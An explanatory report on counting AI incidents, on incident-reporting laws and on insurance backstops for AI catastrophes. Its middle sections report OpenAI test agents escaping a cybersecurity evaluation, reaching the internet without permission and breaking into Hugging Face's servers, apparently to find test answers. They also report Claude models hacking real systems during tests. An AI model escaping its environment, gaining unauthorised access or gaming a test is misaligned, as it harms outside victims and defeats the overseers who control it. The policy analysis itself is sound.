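Suppose one customer-service agent caused 40 incidents last year and another caused 10. The first handled 4 million conversations, so it caused one incident per 100,000. The second handled only 200,000, so it caused one per 20,000, which is five times the rate. A premium depends on this rate, so somebody has to record how much each agent is used as well as the harm it causes. Road safety statisticians similarly divide deaths by miles driven.

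Most public records of AI incidents come from the news. The best known is the AI Incident Database, for which volunteers collect press stories and submissions from the public. It doesn't record how much people use each system, so it lacks the denominator. Its numerator is also incomplete, because companies rarely announce their own failures and journalists lose interest in familiar ones. What the database shows is

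recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that anyone records

If use doubles while the recorded share halves, twice as many incidents occur but the list stays the same length. Readers can't separate the three terms from the list alone.

The AIUC analysis described earlier, which found that incidents per use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, was an attempt to get around this. Its incident index averages four series: press reports from the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosed figures on harmful content, similar figures and account bans from Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. Its usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight.

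The fall is still between 69 and 89 percent when any one series is left out, so no single source is responsible for it. Leaving out both press reports and lawsuits produces a sharp rise instead, partly because most of the companies' own figures for 2023 are missing.

A bigger problem is that not everything the series count is a confirmed harm. A banned account may be a harm prevented, and a lawsuit is an allegation. A company that spends more on detection will also find more to disclose. Trout and colleagues do not present the result as an absolute rate, and they suspect that the press is missing a growing share of incidents. If the share of incidents recorded had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, that would explain the whole improvement. A drop that large across all four series seems unlikely, because better detection raises the companies' figures, but a smaller drop could easily explain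 some of the improvement.

The only comparison within a single company is less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content moderation actions grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about an eighth. Press reports divided by business spending fell by 91 percent over two years. Anyone who quotes a trend in AI incidents should state the denominator.

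Insurers' own claims data is a better basis for setting premiums. An insurer knows how many policies it sold and can ask each customer how much it uses AI, so it has a rough denominator for calculating claim rates. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool this information in a shared database that records the type of system, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and the cause of each event. US antitrust law lets insurers pool claims data under an exemption, but an insurer that understands a new risk better than its rivals would rather keep that advantage. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes so fast that private data will soon be worth little. If so, old data in a shared pool would lose its value just as quickly.

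Records without a denominator can still show how accidents happen. The Closed Claims Project, which American anaesthetists set up in the 1980s, pools malpractice claims that insurers have closed. The claims come without a count of operations, so they can't be used to calculate how often anaesthesia goes wrong. But doctors could see which mistakes recurred, and Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

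### Confidential reports: the aviation model

Near misses produce no claims, so somebody has to volunteer them. In American aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have done so since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It works like this:

1. A pilot who has, for example, descended below the assigned altitude sends a report to NASA, which runs the system and has no power to punish pilots.
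2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the pilot for details.
3. They remove everything that identifies the pilot, and send back the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date, as a receipt.
4. If the hazard is urgent they alert the aviation authorities. The anonymous account can then go into a public database.
5. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds out by other means that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot produces the receipt. The FAA then waives the fine or licence suspension, provided that the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the past five years.

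The protection does not extend to accidents or crimes, so a pilot can't use a report to escape the consequences of a crash.

CSIS proposes an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, modelled on ASRS. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the other three depend on it, because pricing requires data on how often losses occur and how large they are. Trout and colleagues also recommend a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, open to individual employees as well as companies.

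A voluntary database is unlikely to supply the frequency data that CSIS wants from it. NASA warns against using ASRS reports to estimate how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report. A jump in reports about a runway may mean that it has become more dangerous, or that pilots read a warning about it in a newsletter. A system modeled on ASRS would be good at revealing new kinds of failure, but insurers would still have to get their rates from claims, usage records and tests.

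The anonymity ASRS gives reporters may also be hard to copy. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, so removing a name usually hides the reporter. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Trout and colleagues call anonymising incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem", which is more convincing for the many businesses that deploy AI than for the few that develop the strongest models.

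Pilots who report also get protection from licence suspension, which matters because they can lose their living if they are suspended. AI engineers have no such licence, so Congress would have to offer them a different benefit, such as protection from dismissal or a rule against using their reports as evidence in court.

### Compulsory reports

In the other design, a legislature defines the events that companies must report. A company has to notice an event, decide whether it meets the definition, and tell a named agency before a deadline. The agency can then investigate, warn others or publish totals, and a company that fails to report risks a fine. US aviation also uses this design. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, while ASRS collects much of what falls below that threshold.

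Trout and colleagues think some reporting must be compulsory, because developers can't be persuaded to share near misses that could damage their reputations. They point to cybersecurity, where California's data breach law and later federal and EU rules forced companies to disclose attacks. Yet they recommend compulsory disclosure only for severe incidents, which would leave reporting of those near misses voluntary, and the laws passed so far have much the same gap.

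California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
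- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

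A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law firm O'Melveny explains that they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can enforce. The maximum penalty per violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

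The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but insurers are not on the list. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary every year. No report filed under the law seems to be public so far, and until the first summary appears, outsiders have no regular way to learn whether the office has received any.

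New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting for frontier developers, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days, and reports will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. This could be useful because the department also supervises insurers, so it will see both the incidents and the policies meant to cover them. The two states have the same maximum penalties, up to $3 million.

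The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger, which a single death or one badly damaged factory could meet. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models on the EU market, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

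A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and those reports go to national authorities. Trout and colleagues note that much of the EU's incident data will be available only to regulators, so European insurers may learn as little from it as Californian ones.

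### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident.

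The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gives the date of Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees test agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
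| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have compromised part of its research systems, and takes that part offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
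| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's tests, KQED reported. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is mostly OpenAI's account of its own failure, although outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked the main findings.

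### Did anyone have to report it?

The intrusion looks like what California's legislators were worried about, because models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. But nobody was hurt, so it did not meet the reporting triggers for stolen weights or loss of control. The law also lists both evading control and carrying out such an attack as catastrophic conduct, but the damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised.

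The remaining possibility is deception. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not attempts to defeat OpenAI's own controls. A lawyer could argue that the models subverted those controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law also requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and it is debatable whether breaking through a barrier deceives anyone.

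The state did not read the law that broadly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the hack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after making the connection. OpenAI disclosed it publicly two weeks before that deadline.

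SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have covered the case. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of its controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no injury or billion-dollar loss had occurred. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

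The difference matters most for the events in May. If agents reaching the internet without permission had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have passed around 10 June, a month before the intrusion. A report might well have changed nothing, because the Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to stop a test, and OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and let the evaluation run. Still, if an official had asked what the company had done about the incident, someone senior might have looked into it.

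It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in the EU. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so if the duty applied, OpenAI should have reported to the AI Office by about 25 July. But the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a lawyer would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Constantin also notes that the rules may not cover the research model, which did most of the work, because OpenAI had never released it. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement could still have triggered the duty if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office.

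New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. New York's amended act borrows heavily from California's, and if officials read its reporting trigger the same way, an identical intrusion in 2027 would not have to be reported there either. The only difference would be New York's shorter deadline, which doesn't apply to events that don't qualify.

Hugging Face had no duty under these laws because it was the victim, not the models' developer. It could have used California's channel for reports from the public, but on 16 July it didn't yet know that a frontier developer was involved.

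The public learned about the case because two companies chose to publish. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request was partly in OpenAI's own interest, since a stricter law would also bind its competitors, but by making it OpenAI also admitted that the present threshold is too high. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

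### Other tests that reached real systems

Other developers had this problem too. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta disclosed a similar event.

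Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. If that is right, they fall outside California's deception trigger even more clearly than the Hugging Face case. None of them seems to have caused an injury or anything like $1 billion in damage either. So a series of break-ins at several leading developers within a few months probably did not have to be reported in California, where most of those developers are based.

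The UK AI Security Institute has reported a rarer kind of incident count, one that includes the total number of test runs. It found 10 incidents in 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that test is probably between 4 and 15 percent. An insurer can't apply this rate to its customers, who mostly use models for ordinary work with the safeguards switched on. But a developer planning a thousand similar runs should expect about 80 incidents unless it improves its precautions.

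Comparing Anthropic's four incidents with the institute's ten requires knowing how many tests each organisation ran and how carefully it looked for incidents. A developer that discloses four may be less safe than one that discloses none, or it may have searched its records more thoroughly. If buyers, journalists and regulators punish developers for disclosing more incidents, every developer has a reason to stop searching.

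### Will companies tell?

Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their failures, because opponents can use whatever they admit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI after the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Whether or not the suit relies on OpenAI's technical report, lawyers at other developers will probably advise their clients to publish less. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have also helped policyholders bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

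Full immunity would fix the incentive but go too far, since a reckless developer could escape responsibility by filing a report. ASRS avoids this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations, and a similar rule for AI would cover the events of late May but not the Hugging Face intrusion. Legislators could also protect the report but not the underlying facts. A prosecutor could then still subpoena the developer's logs and question its staff, but couldn't use the company's own analysis in court.

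Mandatory reporting helps only if someone can catch a company that stays silent. A $1 million penalty will not deter a company with billions in revenue, especially if only the company knows what happened. The Hugging Face case is reassuring in one respect, because the victim noticed the attack and published first. But when agents misbehave entirely inside a developer's own network, as they did in June, there is no outside victim to report it, so a regulator depends on monitoring records, outside auditors or employees. SB 53 lets employees report concerns to the attorney general, and those reports are also confidential.

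A report can also help attackers. An account of how a model escaped its test environment would help anyone trying to repeat the escape, and naming a flaw in widely used software before the supplier has fixed it puts its users at risk. Security researchers have for decades told the supplier first and published later, and OpenAI did the same with the flaws its models had found.

California keeps incident details secret, which withholds them from attackers but also from insurers. To price a policy, insurers need to know only what kind of system failed, how much harm it did, how many times it had run and, in broad terms, why it failed. An agency could publish that much about most incidents within weeks and hold back the technical account. Developers may still object that, because there are so few of them, everyone will know which one is meant. Being identified would hurt a developer's reputation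 but not endanger the public, so this objection deserves less weight than the risk of helping attackers.

### What near misses can teach

Insurers might learn little about catastrophes from even a complete record of common incidents. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from the site's low rate of personal injuries. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so preventing them had done little to prevent an explosion. A database full of minor incidents, such as AI systems inventing refund policies, could give insurers the same false comfort about the risk of an AI-enabled attack on a power grid.

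The objection is right about incidents that have nothing in common with a catastrophe except that AI was involved. It has much less force against near misses that share its first few steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run 10,000 risky tests a year. In 1 of every 100 the model gets out of its test environment, in 1 of every 50 escapes it breaks into another organisation, and 1 of every 1,000 break-ins does catastrophic damage. The expected number of catastrophes is

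10,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 0.002 a year

or one every 500 years. Nobody can learn that rate by waiting for catastrophes. But the same tests would produce about 100 escapes and two break-ins every year. One year of full reporting would measure the first probability fairly well and give a rough idea of the second, and experts would have to guess only the third.

Even if that guess is badly wrong, halving the number of escapes halves the expected number of catastrophes, as long as the remaining escapes are no more dangerous than before. The calculation leaves out catastrophes that begin in other ways, and escapes by a model capable enough to hide them.

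A fatal crash taught the aviation industry the value of reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA's. The government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) less than two years later.

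OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, and the company had no clear duty to tell anyone. If it had been required to warn other developers, Anthropic and Meta might have checked their own test environments sooner.

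## Who pays above the limit of private insurance

Better incident records would help insurers set prices, but they wouldn't add any money for losses larger than insurers can afford. A financial backstop would, on terms set before anything goes wrong. It is easy to confuse with four other arrangements:

- In a bailout, the government decides after the event whom to rescue and how.
- A loan guarantee for a data centre repays the bank if the borrower can't. It does nothing for a person whom an AI system injures.
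- A liability cap limits how much a company owes. It pays nobody, so if the damage is larger than the cap, the victims bear the rest.
- A compensation fund pays victims directly, often without asking who was at fault. It may cover small losses as well as catastrophes.

### Four sources of money

A large company can set up its own insurance subsidiary, called a captive. The parent puts in capital and pays premiums, and the captive pays the parent's claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea, and CSIS notes that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s. Without reinsurance, a captive only sets aside the developer's own money. If a developer puts $1 billion into a captive and a $600 million claim arrives, the captive can pay it, but the developer still bears the whole loss. A captive also gives the developer access to reinsurers, which mostly sell to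 insurers. If the captive buys reinsurance for losses between $300 million and $1 billion, the reinsurers bear up to $700 million of the loss.

In a mutual, several companies jointly own the insurer that covers them. Suppose five AI developers each pay $200 million a year into one, and after five years without a claim it holds $5 billion. One member then causes an $8 billion loss and goes bankrupt. If that member had saved its contributions on its own, it would have had only $1 billion to cover the loss. The mutual can pay $5 billion and, if its rules allow, collect the remaining $3 billion from the other four members, at $750 million each.

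Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer for frontier developers, partly because members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to supervise each other. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear power companies own. It is currently the only insurer selling the $1.06 billion of cover that each reactor site must have for cleaning up after an accident.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead. Insurers mostly use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose a version for AI. (Reti co-founded a start-up that measures AI risk, and Weil contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues.) It would work like this:

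1. A developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy, say, $500 million of bonds, and the company keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon.
4. If no catastrophe occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their $500 million back.
5. If an event meets the bond's trigger, the company uses some or all of the $500 million to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.

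Reti and Weil guess that investors in the bond would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, but they expect investors to demand a coupon of 10 to 14 percent because that estimate is so uncertain. At 10 percent, the developer would pay $50 million a year on a $500 million bond, so after ten years it would have paid as much as the bond could pay out. Reti and Weil suggest that five developers could share the cost at about $10 million a year each, which would support $350–500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

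In their view, a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the bonds. Many investors also own technology shares, which would probably crash in the same catastrophe, so they might want a discount even if they thought the risk was low. Trout and colleagues add that someone still has to assess the risk before anyone can sell the bonds. In cyber insurance, which has similar problems, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover.

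Under state reinsurance, the government promises to pay part of insurers' claims above a threshold. A private reinsurer needs capital before the loss, while a government can borrow afterwards. *A Federal Reinsurer Could Help*, from the American environmental group NRDC, discusses a proposed federal reinsurer for the worst natural disasters. The proposal relies on the government borrowing more cheaply and reliably than companies can, which would make the reinsurer's prices lower and steadier.

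Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that uses up a $100 billion layer of cover. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Investors who wanted the same multiple of expected loss as in Reti and Weil's estimate would charge $500–700 million a year and have to put up the whole $100 billion in advance. A government could charge much closer to $100 million.

### What the Price-Anderson Act promises

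The usual model for AI proposals is the nuclear industry's arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers harm to the public from reactor accidents. Congress passed the act in 1957 and has extended it to the end of 2065.

The operator of each American nuclear reactor site buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of private insurers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the cover. The AI catastrophe bond would cost more than thirty times as much per dollar of cover.

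If an accident costs more than $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, including operators not involved in the accident. They owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. (Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13 billion.) A 5 percent surcharge can raise a little more. The operators pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens.

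Here is what would happen to a $40 billion loss from an accident at one reactor:

| Who pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Operators of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| The same operators, through the surcharge | $0.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $23.7 billion | $40 billion |

Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the operators' liability stops at the total of the private layers, $16.3 billion in this example. If damages exceed that total, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide full and prompt compensation. Descriptions of this last row often overstate the government's commitment. CSIS writes that the federal government "stands behind both" private layers,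 and Trout and colleagues list the government as the payer of a third layer.

If a federal court finds that the damage may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, one or more compensation plans, and suggested sources of funding. A plan is approved only if the Senate passes a joint resolution within 60 days of session. Congress can also tax the reactor operators to raise the money. Recovering the whole $23.7 billion that way would cost about $250 million per reactor.

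If Congress did nothing, the victims would share $16.3 billion, or about 41 cents for every dollar of damage. They couldn't sue the operator for the rest, because the cap limits its liability.

Collecting the whole layer of private money from operators would take about seven years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. The NRC can ask Congress for an advance to speed up compensation, but the operators' later payments would repay it with interest, so it would not add to the total.

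The federal government pays automatically in two cases under the scheme. It pays damages above the required insurance for reactors too small to join the operators' pool, up to a total of $560 million. It also covers contractors who run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident. The 1957 act also gave large commercial reactors a federal guarantee, which the operators' pool later replaced.

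That history limits what we can conclude about AI from the nuclear precedent. The Congressional Research Service calls the liability limits crucial to establishing the industry in the 1950s, but the government also promised public money then. Operators now run large reactors with a liability cap and only a promise that Congress will consider paying. The industry has kept going without guaranteed public money, though it may have needed that guarantee to start.

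In return for the cap, nuclear operators must accept all liability for harm to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of their legal defences. Victims then don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty valve or prove that anyone was careless. An AI law that copied the cap without these duties would give developers a much better deal than the nuclear industry has.

No accident has tested the upper layers. The largest claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Within days, they were giving evacuated families money for living expenses. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. A similar American accident would have a higher cap because it would involve three reactors, but that cap, $47.8 billion, would cover only about half the damage.

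### Two programmes for terrorism

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program commits federal money in advance. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which can decline it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. After an attack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest if the damage exceeds a certain level.

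Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums last year, its deductible is 20 percent of that, and the government's share above the deductible is 80 percent. On $1.2 billion of claims, the insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government pays the other $800 million.

If the industry's total losses are below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must then recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial policies, as Carpenter describes. In effect, business customers repay the government after a moderate attack, but taxpayers may bear much of the cost of a very large one.

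Britain's Pool Re collects premiums from insurers before losses occur, and the government covers losses that exceed the pool's funds. The government helped insurers set up this mutual after Irish Republican Army bombings in London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. In 2018, Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism. The American programme can also pay for a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism.

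That condition excludes most of what worries AI insurers. Neither a faulty model update nor a gang's use of a model to extort money is terrorism. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes the same point about cyber insurance and recommends a separate federal reinsurance programme for it (FDD (2026)). On 8 December 2026 the House passed an extension of the existing terrorism programme to 2034 and sent it to President Trump (Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

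### Proposals for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a law journal article, proposes three tiers: compulsory insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance. Trout and colleagues outline similar layers and add catastrophe bonds. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act but introduce it in stages, so that officials first collect incident data and find out which losses businesses can't insure.

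| Proposal | Who pays | Trigger | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler | Developers' insurers, then an industry pool, then the federal government | A rare, extreme loss | Influence over safety, through conditions for taking part |
| Trout and colleagues | Insurers, then a mutual and catastrophe bonds, then the government | A loss larger than the private layers; they define no event | Security and transparency requirements, possibly premiums |
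| CSIS | Insurers and developers, then the whole industry, then the federal government | A certified failure of a foundation model, with total losses above a threshold | Private companies keep a stake in preventing losses |
| Reti and Weil | Investors, up to the amount they put in | A court award, a measurable event or a total for the whole industry | Public information about risk, at no cost to taxpayers |

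Stetler's industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, which ordinary insurers handle best. In the nuclear scheme, the operators' pool pays only when losses from an accident exceed the insurers' coverage, which seems a better use of an industry's money.

CSIS mentions about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, similar to the nuclear figures. It considers the order of the layers more important than the amounts. The order does matter, but the amounts determine how much the state risks. With $500 million of private cover and a $20 billion pool, the government would have to pay nearly half of a $40 billion loss.

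Under Trout and colleagues' proposal, the state gets the most in return. A government can ask for safety measures and premiums if it promises money in advance, but it has little time to bargain when arranging a rescue during a crisis. They also suggest that the government could share summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, which insurers couldn't get any other way.

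### A defect that harms thousands of firms a little

A reactor accident happens at a known place and time, but CSIS points out that a defect in an AI model would cause losses at thousands of businesses with no shared regulator. It concludes that an AI backstop needs a new kind of trigger.

Suppose an update makes a popular model miscalculate sales tax. Over two months, 40,000 businesses each lose $250,000, for a total of $10 billion. Each has insurance with a $100,000 retention, so the businesses bear $4 billion and their insurers owe $6 billion.

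A backstop modelled on Price-Anderson covers only what the developer legally owes, which could be far less than the damage. If each business pays the developer $20,000 a year, and its contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the developer owes at most $800 million. Its insurers pay the first $500 million and the industry pool pays the other $300 million, so the government pays nothing, even though the damage is $10 billion. The nuclear scheme avoids this problem because the victims of a reactor accident are members of the public, who have no contract with the operator.

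A backstop modelled on the terrorism programme would cover the insurers of the 40,000 businesses. If 300 similar insurers share the $6 billion, each owes $20 million. With $200 million in premiums and a 20 percent deductible, each has to pay the first $40 million itself, so the government again pays nothing. That is reasonable because the insurers can afford the loss. If each business instead lost $2.5 million and had enough cover for it, each insurer would owe $320 million. The government would pay 80 percent of the amount above the deductible, which is $224 million per insurer, or about $67 billion across the industry. The terrorism model works much better when a loss is spread over many firms.

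Federal reinsurance works only if businesses have cover, because it pays only for claims that insurers owe. If every insurer excluded failures of model providers, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, a federal reinsurer would have no claims from those failures to share, however large the damage. Congress dealt with this problem for terrorism by requiring insurers to offer cover, and an AI programme would probably need the same rule, though businesses that declined the cover would still get nothing.

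Someone also has to decide which losses count. In a computer outage, businesses know within hours what happened, but they might discover the tax errors months apart, and some would have made mistakes without the model. If investigating each of the 40,000 claims cost $10,000, the total would be $400 million. CSIS wants the law to define in advance the kind of failure, the threshold for total losses, and who certifies the event. Otherwise, it warns, lawsuits over whether an event qualifies could take up the programme's first decade.

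Certifying the faulty version of the model and the dates it was in use could limit the dispute. An insurer would then have to show only that its customer used that version, which the developer's records could establish cheaply, and that the loss fits the defect.

The triggers for catastrophe bonds have similar trade-offs. A trigger based on court-awarded damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model being offline for 48 hours, is quick to check but would miss the tax errors, because the model kept working. A trigger based on industry-wide AI losses fits the example best, but a $500 million bond would cover only 5 percent of the $10 billion.

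### Subsidy and carelessness

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy, because its liability cap lowers operators' insurance costs and spares them the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government a modest profit.

The profit doesn't show that the fee is high enough, since even someone who insures a neighbour's house for $1 a year makes a profit until the house burns down. The fee should match the risk, and for AI nobody knows the risk well. A $100 billion federal layer has an expected cost of $100 million a year if the chance of using it all in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Split among five developers, that would be $20 million or $200 million each per year. Either amount would be closer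 to the right price than zero, which is what American insurers pay in advance for federal terrorism cover.

A government backstop can't help insurers much unless it takes on some of their risk, which means it could lose money. Surcharges may eventually repay the government, but it has to find the money first, and after a large enough loss it may never get it all back. Claims that a backstop would be free therefore deserve suspicion, including the proposal in FDD (2025) for federal reinsurance of cyber risk "at no risk to the taxpayer".

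CSIS similarly suggests that if private insurers cope, its backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. But a promise of rescue can make people less careful even if the rescue never happens. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has created moral hazard. The surcharge it uses to recover money may contribute, because it falls on business customers generally, including those of the most careful insurers.

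The size of this problem depends on where the backstop starts. A company can't lose more than it owns, so *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, calls developers "judgment-proof to an extent". Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets. Federal cover that began at $150 billion would hardly change its incentives, since losses that large would already have bankrupted it. But cover that paid its debts above $1 billion would relieve it of $99 billion of its own risk. The Institute for Law & AI also weighs the moral hazard of insurance against the distorted incentives AI companies have without it.

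This is a reason to start the public layer high. It is also a reason not to copy the nuclear cap, at least for developers with the money to pay. A company as large as Google could pay for a $40 billion loss itself, and a $16.3 billion cap would shift most of that loss to victims or taxpayers.

### Does the government already carry the risk?
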